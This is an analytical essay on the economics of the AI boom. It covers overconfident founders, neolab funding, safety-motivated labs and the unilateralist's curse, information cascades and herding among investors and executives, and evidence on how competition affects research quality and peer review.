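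AI founders select themselves in a similar way. Someone who was among the best researchers at Google or OpenAI may have good reason for confidence, but will be competing with others who were also among the best. Still, an experiment with students and small sums can't show how overconfident founders are. In a later study, *Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (2007), Don Moore and Daylian Cain found that people entered too readily when they expected an easy quiz and were much more reluctant when they expected a hard one. Building a frontier model is very hard, though it may not seem so to someone who has already done it. Founders also don't need to be overconfident to enter when investors cover the losses and a small chance of success is worth billions.

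### The neolabs

Neolabs are the clearest examples of companies entering on a small chance of success. Singh reports in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* that The Economist counted 29 founded over two years, which had raised $23 billion in total. Less than 35% of them, or at most ten, had released a commercial product. Slightly more than half had published code, often as a research demonstration.

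Other counts are higher. Radical Ventures' *The Rise of the NeoLab* puts the total at more than 40 companies and $40 billion over three years. Leonis counts 119 companies and $94.3 billion since 2024, but its list includes robotics and AI for scientific research. Both firms are investors with an interest in the subject. There is no agreed definition of a neolab, but Leonis and The Economist agree that the average company has raised about $800 million and that most have little or nothing to sell.

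The large rounds have gone to companies with very different plans:

| Company | Money raised | Valuation | Product on sale at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines | $2 billion, July 2025 | $12 billion | None |
| Recursive Superintelligence | $650 million, May 2026 | $4.65 billion | None |
| Safe Superintelligence | $5 billion from Nvidia, July 2026 | $32 billion before this investment | None |
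| Flapping Airplanes | $1 billion, autumn 2026 | $1.5 billion in January | None |
| Discovery Loop | $1.2 billion, December 2026 | Undisclosed | None |

Thinking Machines was a few months old when it raised its $2 billion. Nearly two thirds of its staff had come from OpenAI, according to BusinessLive's *Nvidia and Jane Street back Mira Murati's AI start-up* (2025). It has since released Tinker, a service that lets researchers and developers adapt existing models to their own purposes. Recursive Superintelligence, which wants to build AI that improves itself, had fewer than 30 employees when it raised its money, according to The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026).

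Safe Superintelligence has gone furthest in delaying a product. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, started the company with two colleagues in June 2024 to build superintelligence, AI that surpasses people across a broad range of tasks. It has raised about $8 billion in total, Singh reports, citing The Economist. According to Mint, Sutskever has been frank with investors about his intentions. On a podcast in November 2025, he said he had some promising ideas and wanted to investigate them, but he did not promise that they would lead to a breakthrough, a product or revenue.

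Nvidia's investment in Safe Superintelligence shows that an investor can have more than one reason to fund a new lab. The $5 billion figure comes from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg, and 华尔街见闻's *报道：英伟达将向Ilya Sutskever的AI研究实验室投资50亿美元* adds that the lab will get access to Nvidia's next generation of chips. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that the lab expects the money to increase its computing power tenfold within twelve months. Nvidia will presumably get some of its money back as payment for chips. Its stake gives it a share in the lab's success, and it will have helped to create a customer even if the lab fails. A chip maker can therefore gain from a new lab even if the added competition leaves the labs as a group worse off.

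Discovery Loop shows how willing investors are to pay for a team. Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, announced the company on 5 August 2026 with Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals, all from Google. They want to automate the cycle of proposing an idea, running an experiment and learning from the result, starting with AI research itself. Jacobs, in *Radical Reads Jeff Dean on Launching Discovery Loop*, writes that the team had presented its slides to his firm, Radical Ventures, only a few weeks earlier. According to the Vietnamese news site Znews, Vinod Khosla, whose fund led the round with Radical, said that with a team like this he did not need to know what they were working on before investing.

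The founders of Discovery Loop had not yet hired any staff or rented an office. About a month later, the press reported that the company was seeking money at a valuation of $50 billion, weeks after it had sought $1 billion at a valuation of around $10 billion. According to Mint's *AI Startup Discovery Loop, founded by former Google Chief Scientist Jeff Dean*, the terms could change and the deal might not happen.

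On 2 December the company said it had closed a first round of $1.2 billion, with money from Alphabet, the venture funds and more than 200 individuals (CNA, *Ex-Google chief scientist Jeff Dean's AI startup Discovery Loop raises $1.2 billion*). That is about $28 million for each of its 43 people. Dean called the round oversubscribed, meaning investors offered more than the company would take, but gave no valuation and no date for a product (Infobae, *Jeff Dean, exjefe científico de Google, recaudó USD 1.200 millones*, 2026). He also claimed that his staff were at least ten times as productive as people at other organisations he knew, but did not publish the data behind the claim.

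Alphabet's chief executive had tried to persuade the four to stay. When they left anyway, Alphabet bought a share of whatever they might build and agreed to supply their computing power for the first year.

Investors in neolabs, like those in biotechnology, pay for years of research before there is anything to sell. Biotechnology investors can raise or lower a company's value after each stage of clinical trials, but neolabs have no such stages. Leonis found that investors look instead at who the founders are, who will join them and how eager other investors seem to be. These factors are reasonable to consider when there is little other evidence, but they are better evidence of a team's reputation than of whether its idea works.

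Ashu Garg, a partner at the venture firm Foundation Capital, expects the vast majority of neolabs to produce something only slightly better than what already exists, which he thinks won't matter. Even if he is right, investors may still do well, provided one of the exceptions is successful enough. Stefano Ermon, a Stanford professor who raised $50 million for his own neolab, told the Wall Street Journal, "It's now or never." He had noticed both how large the potential rewards were and that funding might soon run out.

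### Founding a company because AI is dangerous

Some founders give a reason unrelated to money. They say they started companies to build advanced AI because they believe it could be catastrophic.

The argument for entering has changed little in a decade. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be better if someone other than Google did it first. That December they and others launched OpenAI as a non-profit. The launch announcement, *Introducing OpenAI*, said the world would need a leading research institution able to put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. OpenAI's 2018 charter added that OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge of AI to influence how the technology affects society, because arguing for safety and good policy would not be enough.

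Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company argued that some dangers appear only in very capable models, so safety researchers need to study such models. It has since described its position as a calculated bet that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have careful developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. Sutskever and his co-founders wrote in 2024 that Safe Superintelligence would advance its systems' abilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, and that having no products to sell would protect it from short-term commercial pressure. Thinking Machines has also said it wants to build safer AI than its rivals. Dean has said that he and his co-founders might act against Discovery Loop's financial interest for the good of society.

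The argument assumes that other companies would build the technology at about the same time even if the new company didn't exist. It also assumes that the new company will behave better than the rest, and will continue to when doing so becomes expensive.

Critics reply that every such lab is another competitor. OpenAI was meant to be a counterweight to Google, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, but both Google and OpenAI kept developing AI. Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines later took more people from OpenAI. Each new lab also hires scarce researchers and buys more chips. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, told WIRED that competition between developers could make it harder to put safety first.

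The two sides need to settle how a careful new lab would affect the other labs, because that matters much more than the new lab's own carefulness. Suppose, using invented numbers, that four labs each have a 5% chance of causing a disaster, independently of one another. The chance of at least one disaster is then 18.5%. Adding a fifth lab with a 1% chance raises the total to 19.4% if the other labs' risks stay the same. If the new lab's research or example cuts the risk at each of the other four to about 4.8%, the total returns to 18.5%, and larger cuts bring it lower. But if the extra competition raises the risk at each of the four to 6%, the total rises to 22.7%.

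Founders say this effect can be good because a careful company at the frontier can share safety methods, show customers that they need not choose between safety and quality, and speak to governments with authority. It can also promise to hold back. OpenAI's charter committed it to stop competing with any careful project that came close to building human-level AI first, and to start helping that project. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that, on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised the company would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe and would not bend to business or political pressure.

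The weakness in this reply is that a lab important enough to change its rivals' safety practices also tends to make them hurry. A small lab's entry may hardly speed anything up, but it probably does little to change how others behave either. The founders could still be right if they have influenced standards more than speed, which depends on what their labs have actually done.

Promises to hold back also become harder to keep as a company grows. OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019 because it needed more money for computing than it could raise as a non-profit. Anthropic has committed to buy nearly $900 billion of computing power, which it will have to pay for largely by selling the systems it has promised to pace.

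Nobody can tell from founding statements how much concern for safety motivated a company's founders. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, so greed is unlikely to explain everything they do. But someone who sincerely believes the world needs their company, and who will become very rich if it succeeds, has little incentive to look for flaws in that belief.

### The unilateralist's curse

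Too many founders might enter even if all of them were sincere and thought the question through. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explain why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). They consider a group of people who share a good aim, any one of whom can take an action that affects everyone. Each makes an honest but imperfect estimate of whether the action would do more good than harm. If it would be harmful, most of them may see that and refrain, but it will still happen if just one person is too optimistic about it.

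Suppose that founding another frontier lab would do more harm than good, and that each of *N* groups has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one of them enters is

1 − 0.9ᴺ

If each group independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 41% with five groups and 88% with twenty. To bring the chance for twenty groups down to 10%, each group would have to cut its own error rate to about 0.5%.

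The problem resembles the one in the trivia experiment, but ordinary errors are enough to cause it, even without overconfidence, because the people who act are those who happened to err on the side of optimism. Bostrom and his colleagues therefore recommend that people in this position be more reluctant to act than their own judgement suggests. Such people could discuss the evidence with the others and abide by a joint decision, or consider what they can infer from the fact that others with similar aims have chosen not to act. The second is difficult in AI, since researchers who consider founding a lab and decide against it rarely announce their decision.

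The 88% figure is not an estimate for AI, because it assumes independent errors. Many founders of safety-minded labs had worked together and shared the same evidence and assumptions, so their errors were probably correlated. If either all twenty groups erred or none did, the chance that at least one would enter would be 10%. The curse also applies best to the first entry. Once several companies are at the frontier, the next founder decides only whether one more company will build the technology, not whether anyone will. That decision might do less harm on its own, but each founder can use the same reason to enter, and the harm may add up.

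## Are entrants following the evidence or each other?

People who decide against founding an AI lab rarely announce it. Someone considering founding one therefore sees mainly the many able people who went ahead, and may reasonably treat their choices as evidence for doing the same.

Many people may make the same choice for at least four reasons. They may all have seen the same good evidence. They may be in an information cascade, in which each person rationally ignores their own evidence and copies earlier choices, because those choices outweigh it. They may be protecting their reputations, since a mistake that everyone made harms a career less than one made alone. Or they may gain something real from being where others are, such as a supply of trained staff. Economists use "herding" for the second and third of these.

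### How a cascade starts

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, showed that sensible people can copy each other and end up worse off as a group. In his best-known example, 100 people choose between two restaurants. General opinion slightly favours restaurant A, but 99 of the 100 have a private tip that B is better. If the one person with a tip for A chooses first, the second person infers that tip, and it cancels out their own tip for B. The second person then follows general opinion and goes to A, and so does everyone after them.

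*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) presents a similar model. For example, suppose a venture is equally likely to be good or bad, and people decide one after another whether to enter. Each has a private signal, perhaps from their own research, that is right 70% of the time. They can see earlier decisions but not the signals behind them. They enter if they think the venture is more likely good than bad, and toss a coin if they find the odds even.

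The first person simply follows their signal. If the first person enters, a second person with a good signal enters too. A second person with a bad signal has one signal each way, and tosses a coin. The chance that both enter is therefore

- 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 59.5% if the venture is good
- 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 19.5% if it is bad

Now suppose both have entered and the third person's signal is bad. A bad signal has a 30% chance if the venture is good and a 70% chance if it is bad, so the probability that the venture is good is

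(0.595 × 0.3) / (0.595 × 0.3 + 0.195 × 0.7) = 57%

The third person enters despite the bad signal and would also have entered with a good one, so the fourth person learns nothing from the third's entry. The fourth is in the same position as the third and also enters, as does everyone later.

If the venture is bad, a mistaken rush thus starts after two people 19.5% of the time. The first two people make different choices 21% of the time, in which case their choices cancel out and the third person starts afresh. This makes the chance of an eventual mistaken rush 0.195 / (1 − 0.21), or 24.7%. One person acting alone on a private signal would be wrong 30% of the time, so a crowd of thousands does only slightly better than one person. Eleven people who shared their signals and followed the majority would be wrong only 7.8% of the time.

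The exact figure depends on the assumption that people flip a coin when they find the odds even. If they follow their own signal instead, the chance of a mistaken rush falls to 15.5%.

Cascades are also fragile. A thousand entrants provide no more evidence than the first two did, so a single public report, even one no more reliable than one person's signal, is enough to make the next person with a bad signal stay out. Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel (2023) built a related mechanism into a model of the whole economy. In it, investors who start out too optimistic about a new technology spend heavily, others mistake the spending for proof that the technology is good, and the boom ends when they discover the error.

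The simple model leaves out two things that matter in AI. First, it only lets people enter or stay out, whereas companies also choose how much to spend, and a large sum can reveal how confident they are. In theory, these signals can stop a herd from forming, although herds can reappear when investors also choose when to move. Second, the model assumes that a venture is worth the same however many people enter, which is untrue if they are competing for one prize.

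### Cascades in the laboratory

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested whether people behave this way in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). They chose one of two urns at random without telling the students which. One urn held two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, and the other held one marked *a* and two marked *b*, so a single draw pointed to the correct urn two times in three. Each student in turn saw one draw in private and then guessed which urn it came from, and everyone heard the guess. A correct guess earned $2.

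A cascade was possible in 56 rounds and formed in 41 of them. Some cascades were mistaken because the first draws happened to point to the wrong urn. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, repeated the experiment and added a version that rewarded students for conforming. They observed substantial cascades in that version too.

These students' only evidence was one draw and the earlier guesses, and they knew exactly how reliable everyone's draw was. An investor in AI can commission more research, and has to guess how much other investors know. The experiments therefore show that cascades happen under the right conditions, but not how often those conditions occur in business.

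### Reputation and real gains

A manager may follow the crowd even with good private evidence that the crowd is wrong. In *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Scharfstein and Stein (1990) model managers who copy each other's investments because they worry about how the job market will judge them. They assume that able managers tend to see the same truth while poor ones see unrelated noise, so agreeing with other managers is a sign of ability.

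An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose half of all managers are able. Able managers all receive the same signal about a venture, which is right 70% of the time, and the rest might as well toss a coin. One manager has entered, and a second must decide. If investors assume that each manager is acting on their own signal, they will judge the second one as follows:

| Second manager's choice | Chance that the manager is able, if the venture succeeds | Chance that the manager is able, if it fails |
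|---|---|---|
| Enters too | 64% | 53% |
| Stays out | 20% | 47% |

Entering is better for the manager's reputation in both cases. Even when the venture fails, a manager who joined looks slightly more able than one who was right to stay out. Investors who realise that managers copy each other will stop being impressed by those who join, but they may still think badly of one who doesn't. In a published comment on the paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that, except in special cases, this kind of herding doesn't require able managers to see the same thing.

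Companies can benefit from making the same choices as others even when nobody is mistaken or hiding anything. A company that trains language models on Nvidia chips can use software that thousands of engineers already know, and hire people who have done the same work elsewhere. Competition can have a similar effect by making it worse to be left out. If customers will switch to whichever company has the best model, one company's spending gives the others a reason to spend, regardless of what they think that company knows.

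### "The risk of underinvesting"

Executives at the largest spenders have defended their plans in much the same words for over two years. On Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024) in July, an analyst asked Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, whether the industry might have built too much computing capacity by the following year. He replied that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting", and that spare data centres would remain useful for Google's other products for a long time.

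Mark Zuckerberg defended Meta's AI spending in September 2025. Smith (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta 'misspending a couple of hundred billion'*, quotes him as saying that wasting that much would be very unfortunate but that "the risk is higher on the other side". He argued that a company that builds for superintelligence in five years will be out of position if it proves possible in three. He also accepted that AI investment could collapse (Fortune, 2025).

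Executives were still making this argument in 2026. In October Ruth Porat, Alphabet's president, said of long-term investment, "By the time you need it, it's too late" (Lake 2026, *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI to win*). Kiplinger's *What Tech Leaders Have Said About an AI Bubble* collects statements from several other executives. In April Andy Jassy of Amazon denied that AI was overhyped or in a bubble, at least for Amazon, and said he expected good returns. In September Sam Altman said he was worried about the world's plans to build computing capacity, though not about OpenAI's.

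These statements are compatible with a carefully reasoned bet. Suppose building too much would waste $200 billion and building too late would cost a company $1 trillion in lost business. The company should then build if the chance of high demand is above one in six. An executive who thinks demand will probably disappoint can therefore still be right to build.

But an executive who was herding would say the same thing. The statement compares two losses but doesn't show whether the estimate of demand came from the company's own research or from watching rivals build. An executive worried about reputation could also sincerely call underinvesting the greater risk, because it would be the greater risk to his or her own career.

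The cost of being late also depends on what rivals do. Suppose being late costs a company $1 trillion if its rivals build but only $100 billion if they wait. A company whose rivals are waiting should then build only if the chance of high demand is above two in three. If every company puts that chance at 40%, each will do what the others do. They might all prefer to have waited together, even though none of them ignored evidence or misjudged the odds. Kiplinger reports that Dario Amodei described something close to this in December 2025, when he said that competition put a lot of pressure on companies "to push things".

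### Growth against signs of imitation

The best evidence that companies are responding to the same good news, rather than to each other, is that customers keep buying. Revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic has grown very fast. Google's cloud business, which rents out computing power, took in just over $10 billion in the quarter that Pichai was defending in 2024. Two years later its quarterly revenue was $24.8 billion, up 82% from a year earlier. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) attributed the growth to strong demand for AI. Revenue passed $30 billion in the next quarter. Google has not seen the glut that the analyst feared, and Porat says the company is still short of capacity.

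The technology has also improved in ways that anyone can check. GPT-2 could write a few coherent paragraphs in 2019, and current models write working programs. Companies that saw this would probably have invested more even without knowing each other's plans.

Porat goes too far in arguing that it is illogical to see such a shortage of capacity and still doubt that the spending will earn a return. A shortage shows that customers want more at today's prices, but the data centres have to earn money for years. Some of those customers are also AI companies spending investors' money, so part of the demand reflects how many others have entered. Google's cash position has also worsened as its sales have grown. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet spent $9.07 billion more than its operations brought in, according to The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens*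 (2026).

Meta's evidence is weaker because it has no comparable cloud business. Zuckerberg told investors in October that its investments were paying off, and Meta (2026) reported revenue up 26% in a year. Most of that revenue comes from advertising, which AI may have improved. NDTV Profit's *Meta Touts AI Progress While Escalating Its Bet On The Market* (2026) reports that Muse, the new AI agent he pointed to, had attracted more than 10 million users in the United States and Canada in six weeks. That is encouraging for a new product, but it is weak evidence that at least $135 billion of capital spending in one year will pay off.

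Most signs of imitation come from people inside the industry. Fast Company's *Is there an AI bubble* (2025) quotes Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, as saying that amid such excitement "every experiment gets funded" and investors struggle to tell good ideas from bad. Pichai saw "elements of irrationality" in the market. Altman complained that new computing companies were announcing huge projects without the revenue or customers to support them. These opinions are informed, but executives tend to see irrationality in other companies rather than their own.

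Leonis Capital found that investors in neolabs look at how eager other investors seem. These investors have little evidence of their own, so they have more reason to copy others. Imitation therefore probably explains more of the money going into neolabs than of the spending on cloud computing, where companies can see their own order books. Rivalry seems to matter in both.

Later success doesn't show whether entrants followed the evidence or each other. In the worked example, if the venture is good, the crowd rushes in about three times in four, but nearly everyone in that rush is copying. A crowd that responds sensibly to good evidence will also sometimes lose money.

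### What would tell them apart

The most direct evidence would be what entrants believed before they saw others move. *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory* (Kariv, 2004) describes an experiment that collected such evidence by asking people how strong a private signal would have to be to change their choice. A person is in a cascade if no signal would change their choice, but has only happened to agree with the rest if a strong enough signal still would. For a company, the nearest equivalent would be internal forecasts written before its rivals announced their plans. If those forecasts were gloomy and the company still entered after its rivals did, with no new evidence about customers or technology, it was probably following its rivals.

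Reactions to bad news would also help distinguish the two. A cascade can collapse after a minor disappointment, while people responding to plentiful shared evidence should adjust only a little. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that conformity based on real gains becomes more stable as more people join. Alphabet is a small test. Its shares fell by more than 6% the day after it raised its spending forecast in July 2026, and by more than 10% in after-hours trading when it reported its October results. It still kept the forecast and said that spending would rise significantly in 2027. That counts against a fragile cascade among its managers, but not against rivalry or a fear of being the only one to cut back.

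Researchers could also look for investors who learned by chance that a respected fund had backed a company, and compare them with similar investors who hadn't heard. If the news made investors more likely to back the same company on the same terms, they were learning from the fund's choice, unless the fund's backing had itself made the company more valuable.

To test whether executives follow each other to protect their reputations, researchers could compare hired chief executives with founders whom shareholders can't dismiss. Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's votes, so he has less reason than Pichai or Jassy to fear for his job, yet he has spent just as boldly. One founder is far too small a sample to settle the question, and he may care about his reputation for reasons other than keeping his job.

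The most direct test requires private forecasts, which earnings calls, interviews and share prices don't contain. Leonis's report shows that investors watch each other, but not what they would have done if they hadn't.

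## What has the rush done to the quality of AI research?

Many researchers work on the same problems at the same time, whether they are following the evidence or each other. This competition could make research worse by making people hurry. That is hard to test in AI because nobody has an objective score for how carefully a team worked. The best causal evidence comes from structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and have such scores.

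### Racing to publish in structural biology

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, start from a model of two scientists who may be working on the same project. Each first decides how much to spend on getting the project started, and spending more improves the odds of success. A scientist who succeeds then decides how long to work before publishing, without knowing whether the other has started too. She chooses the time *m* that maximises

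e^(−rm) × P × Q(m) × [πθ₁ + (1 − π)θ₂]

P is the project's potential, Q(m) is the share of that potential she achieves by working for time *m*, and π is her chance of publishing first. θ₁ and θ₂ are the credit for publishing first and second. The first term discounts later rewards. Working longer raises Q but lowers π.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that six months of work achieves 80% of a project's potential and twelve months achieves 95%. The first team to publish gets full credit and the second gets half. If there is a rival, the quick version has a 75% chance of coming first and the careful version 25%. Leaving out the discount for delay, the scientist's expected credit, as a share of the project's potential, is:

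| Chance that there is a rival | Careful version | Quick version |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 80% |
| 50% | 77% | 75% |
| 70% | 70% | 73% |
| 100% | 59% | 70% |

The scientist should take her time as long as the chance of a rival is below about 59%. The project's importance, P, doesn't change this, because it multiplies both columns equally. Importance makes scientists hurry only by attracting rivals, so the model predicts that they will do their worst work on the most important projects.

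Hill and Stein tested this with the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where most journals require structural biologists to deposit their results. They used 20,434 proteins whose structures nobody had deposited before, all solved by X-ray crystallography. In this method, a scientist grows crystals of the protein, fires X-rays at them and fits a model of the atoms to the resulting pattern. Their quality index combined three scores: how much detail the X-ray data contain, how well the model fits data held back from the fitting, and how many of the protein's bonds have implausible angles. The archive calculates or checks these scores, so authors can't inflate them.

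The researchers estimated each protein's potential by predicting its structure's citations from facts available beforehand, such as the organism and the number of earlier papers about the protein. Proteins at the 90th percentile of potential were nearly four percentage points more likely to be in a race between teams than those at the 10th, up from about 6%. Scientists also finished them about two and a half months sooner, and the resulting structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

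Hill and Stein checked whether the effect arose because promising proteins are harder to solve. Accounting for the proteins' size, which strongly predicts quality, reduced the effect by only about 10%. They also compared ordinary laboratories with structural genomics groups, which receive public money to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups had less reason to race because they published papers on only 19% of their structures, while ordinary laboratories did so on 83%. Both did about equally well on unpromising proteins, but the gap in quality between them widened as the proteins' potential rose. By this comparison, competition accounts for a fall in quality of 0.4 standard deviations.

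That estimate is probably cautious. The structural genomics groups also did somewhat worse on promising proteins, perhaps because those proteins had some hidden difficulty or because the groups cared a little about being first. If they did care about being first, the true effect of competition is larger than 0.4.

A rough structure may be enough to understand what a protein does, but about 35% of the ordinary laboratories' structures lacked the detail that one guideline recommends for designing drugs. Later teams closed about three quarters of the quality gap by solving the same proteins again, usually with new crystals and new experiments. Assuming $120,000 a structure, Hill and Stein estimate that these improvements have cost $2.3–6.6 billion since 1971, or $1.5–8.8 billion allowing for uncertainty in the cost per structure. These estimates leave out whatever other scientists gained from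 having a rough structure sooner.

### How much of this applies to AI?

Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment. Structural biologists who read that a rival was very likely said they would spend 11 months finishing a project, while those who read that a rival was unlikely said 17 months. The first group also planned slightly fewer checks. Researchers in other fields, from ecology to optics, mostly answered the same way. The experiment did not cover computer science, and only about 8% of the researchers contacted in the wider survey replied. What people say they would do may also differ from what they do.

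The result holds in another field only if researchers agree on which projects are promising, they lose something by coming second, and quality depends on steady work. The first two conditions seem true of the crowded parts of AI, where public rankings of models show everyone which results would attract attention. The third fits tasks like running more comparisons or checking code, but it fits less well when a paper's value comes from one lucky idea.

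Hurried papers are also harder to correct in some fields than in others. Hill and Stein contrast protein crystals with a 1960 survey of birds' egg proteins, which later researchers could extend without repeating any of it. Much AI research is like the egg survey, because anyone can correct an error in published code and run it again. Training a very large model is more like growing a crystal, since an early mistake may mean starting again, which few outsiders can afford. Companies also keep most of their training code private. Competition probably does make some AI researchers cut corners, but neither the 0.4 standard deviations nor the billions of dollars can be used as an estimate for AI.

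### Seven million computer science papers

In the largest study of computer science itself, *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) examined whether the rush has narrowed what researchers work on. They argue that a breakthrough draws people away from other approaches and so uses up the variety of ideas from which the next breakthrough would have come.

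The researchers analysed 7.2 million English-language papers from 1990 to 2025. They took the ten most distinctive keywords from each abstract and calculated a Gini coefficient for each year, a measure of inequality that is zero when all keywords are equally common and approaches one when a few dominate. The coefficient had been flat for decades, then rose from 0.26 in 2017 to 0.33 in 2025. The same measure for citations rose from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69 before easing. Over those years AI grew from 40% of computer science papers to over 55%.

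Lu and colleagues also followed 3.7 million authors. For each year, they assigned each author to the field (AI, computer systems or theory) that accounted for most of that person's papers, and they counted a move whenever an author's field changed. Of the 918,862 moves, 53.8% were into AI.

As many as 46.2% of the moves may have been out of AI, so the percentages establish only that there were at least about 70,000 more moves into AI than out of it over 36 years. AI gained more people than it lost every year, but some of these moves may involve little change. A network engineer who starts using machine learning can count as an AI researcher if the database classes the new papers as AI, and someone who alternates between two subjects counts as moving each time.

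Lu and colleagues describe the researchers who move into AI as mid-career and of moderately high standing. In their statistical model, the chance of moving peaks at the 82nd percentile of past publication output and at an "age" of 31.8, which they define as years since a person's first paper. Someone who first published at 25 would be nearly 57 at the peak, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that late-career researchers do not retrain. But the estimate doesn't mean that people in their fifties make most of the moves, because it holds constant how long people have worked in their current subfield, and those who have been there longer are less likely to switch.

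### Did crowding narrow the field?

Lu and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the transformer, but that design first appeared in June 2017, so most papers published that year can't have been a response to it. The published curves also show three-year averages, which makes the exact turning point uncertain. Deep learning had been spreading since 2012, helped by cheaper computing and free software, and may have started the narrowing before the transformer accelerated it.

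The Gini tends to rise as a collection of papers grows, even if researchers' interests stay the same. In a collection of one paper, each of the ten keywords appears once and the Gini is zero. As papers are added, common words accumulate thousands of uses while rare ones still appear once or twice. Lu and colleagues checked that the result held with five or fifteen keywords per paper, but that doesn't address the size of the collection. Size is unlikely to explain the whole rise, because the measure stayed flat before 2017 even though computer science was already growing. Drawing the same number of papers from every year would show how much of the rise is due to size.

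Researchers who use the same methods also tend to use the same words. If a doctor studying scans and an engineer studying traffic both use transformers, their abstracts will look more alike, although they are working on different problems. Since late 2022, language models have also helped write many abstracts, which may have made the vocabulary more uniform. Their use can't explain why the rise began in 2017, but it may explain some of the later increase.

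The evidence that ideas are running out has similar problems. Lu and colleagues treat each noun as an idea. A noun counts as established when at least ten papers use it in each of two consecutive years, and as dead when it is not established for three years in a row. New nouns became more common after the 2012 image-recognition breakthrough and again after 2017, but each rise was followed by a decline. The total number of living nouns also fell below what a standard growth curve would predict, and it fell further after the second breakthrough.

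Counting nouns misses new ideas that reuse old words, such as "attention", "diffusion" and "transformer". The latest figures are also the least complete, because the data come from a December 2025 copy of a database that takes time to list new papers. Lu and colleagues accept that the years since 2022 are too few for a firm conclusion.

Some of their own results also count against a simple account of exhaustion. AI continued to produce more new nouns and lose fewer old ones than the rest of computer science, and its lead grew with each breakthrough. So if the rush is using up variety, the loss may be mainly in subjects that people are leaving. Structural biology went through a similar cycle after a new kind of microscopy matured in the 2010s, which suggests the pattern is not peculiar to AI. The rise and fall may be normal for any successful method, with or without a harmful rush.

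The study gives good evidence that computer scientists' attention has become more concentrated, but much weaker evidence that this has made later discoveries less likely, because nobody can observe which breakthroughs researchers would have made in a less crowded field.

### Reviewers and their confidence

A rush into AI should visibly strain peer review, in which other researchers judge a paper before publication. Each submission needs several reviewers, and newcomers write papers before they have the experience to judge other people's.

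Lu and colleagues collected 73,089 reviews from 45 conferences and workshops between 2017 and 2025. Many reviewers must rate their own confidence, and the average fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a scale from zero to five. The researchers suggest it fell because more reviewers are inexperienced, more papers use AI methods outside a reviewer's expertise, and organisers find it harder to match papers to experts.

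These explanations are reasonable, but the sample of conferences also changed. Nearly all the reviews from before 2021 come from a single conference, ICLR. Later years include NeurIPS, large computer vision conferences and small workshops. A fall in the average could therefore reflect the different mix of conferences, as well as any change in the reviewers at each one.

Another difficulty is that the researchers made the scales comparable by stretching each conference's scores so that the lowest became zero and the highest became five. A four becomes 3.75 at a conference where scores ran from one to five, but 2.5 at a workshop where they ran from three to five. That difference is larger than the whole reported decline. Confidence fell at both AI and non-AI events, but the trend at ICLR alone, on its original scale, would be more convincing.

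Less confident reviewers don't necessarily write worse reviews, since a careful newcomer may be modest and an expert may be confidently wrong. Lu and colleagues go further and claim that acceptance increasingly resembles a coin flip, which NeurIPS has tested directly.

In 2014, the organisers of the NeurIPS conference sent about a tenth of submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed about whether to accept 26% of them. The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 23% that time. In both years, about half of the accepted papers would have changed if the conference had repeated the review.

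That is a lot of luck, but two committees that each picked a quarter of the papers at random would disagree about even more of them, 37.5%. Reviewing was also no less consistent in the second experiment, although submissions had risen from 1,678 to 9,122, so that growth can't have made decisions much more random. The conference received 21,575 submissions in 2025, and the 2021 result can't show whether reviewing is still as consistent.

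### Errors, invented citations and machine-written reviews

Published papers seem to contain more errors than before. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used a language model to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas or figures that contradict the text. The average number it found per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Human experts checked 316 of the suspected mistakes and confirmed 83% of them. Most were minor, and longer papers have more room for mistakes, so the increase doesn't show that conclusions have become less reliable.

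Other errors come from careless use of language models, which sometimes invent references. In early 2026 GPTZero, which sells software for detecting machine-written text, reported about 100 invented citations in roughly 50 (about 1%) of the 4,841 accepted NeurIPS papers it had scanned. An invented citation means the authors didn't check their references and the reviewers missed it, but the paper's experiments may still be sound.

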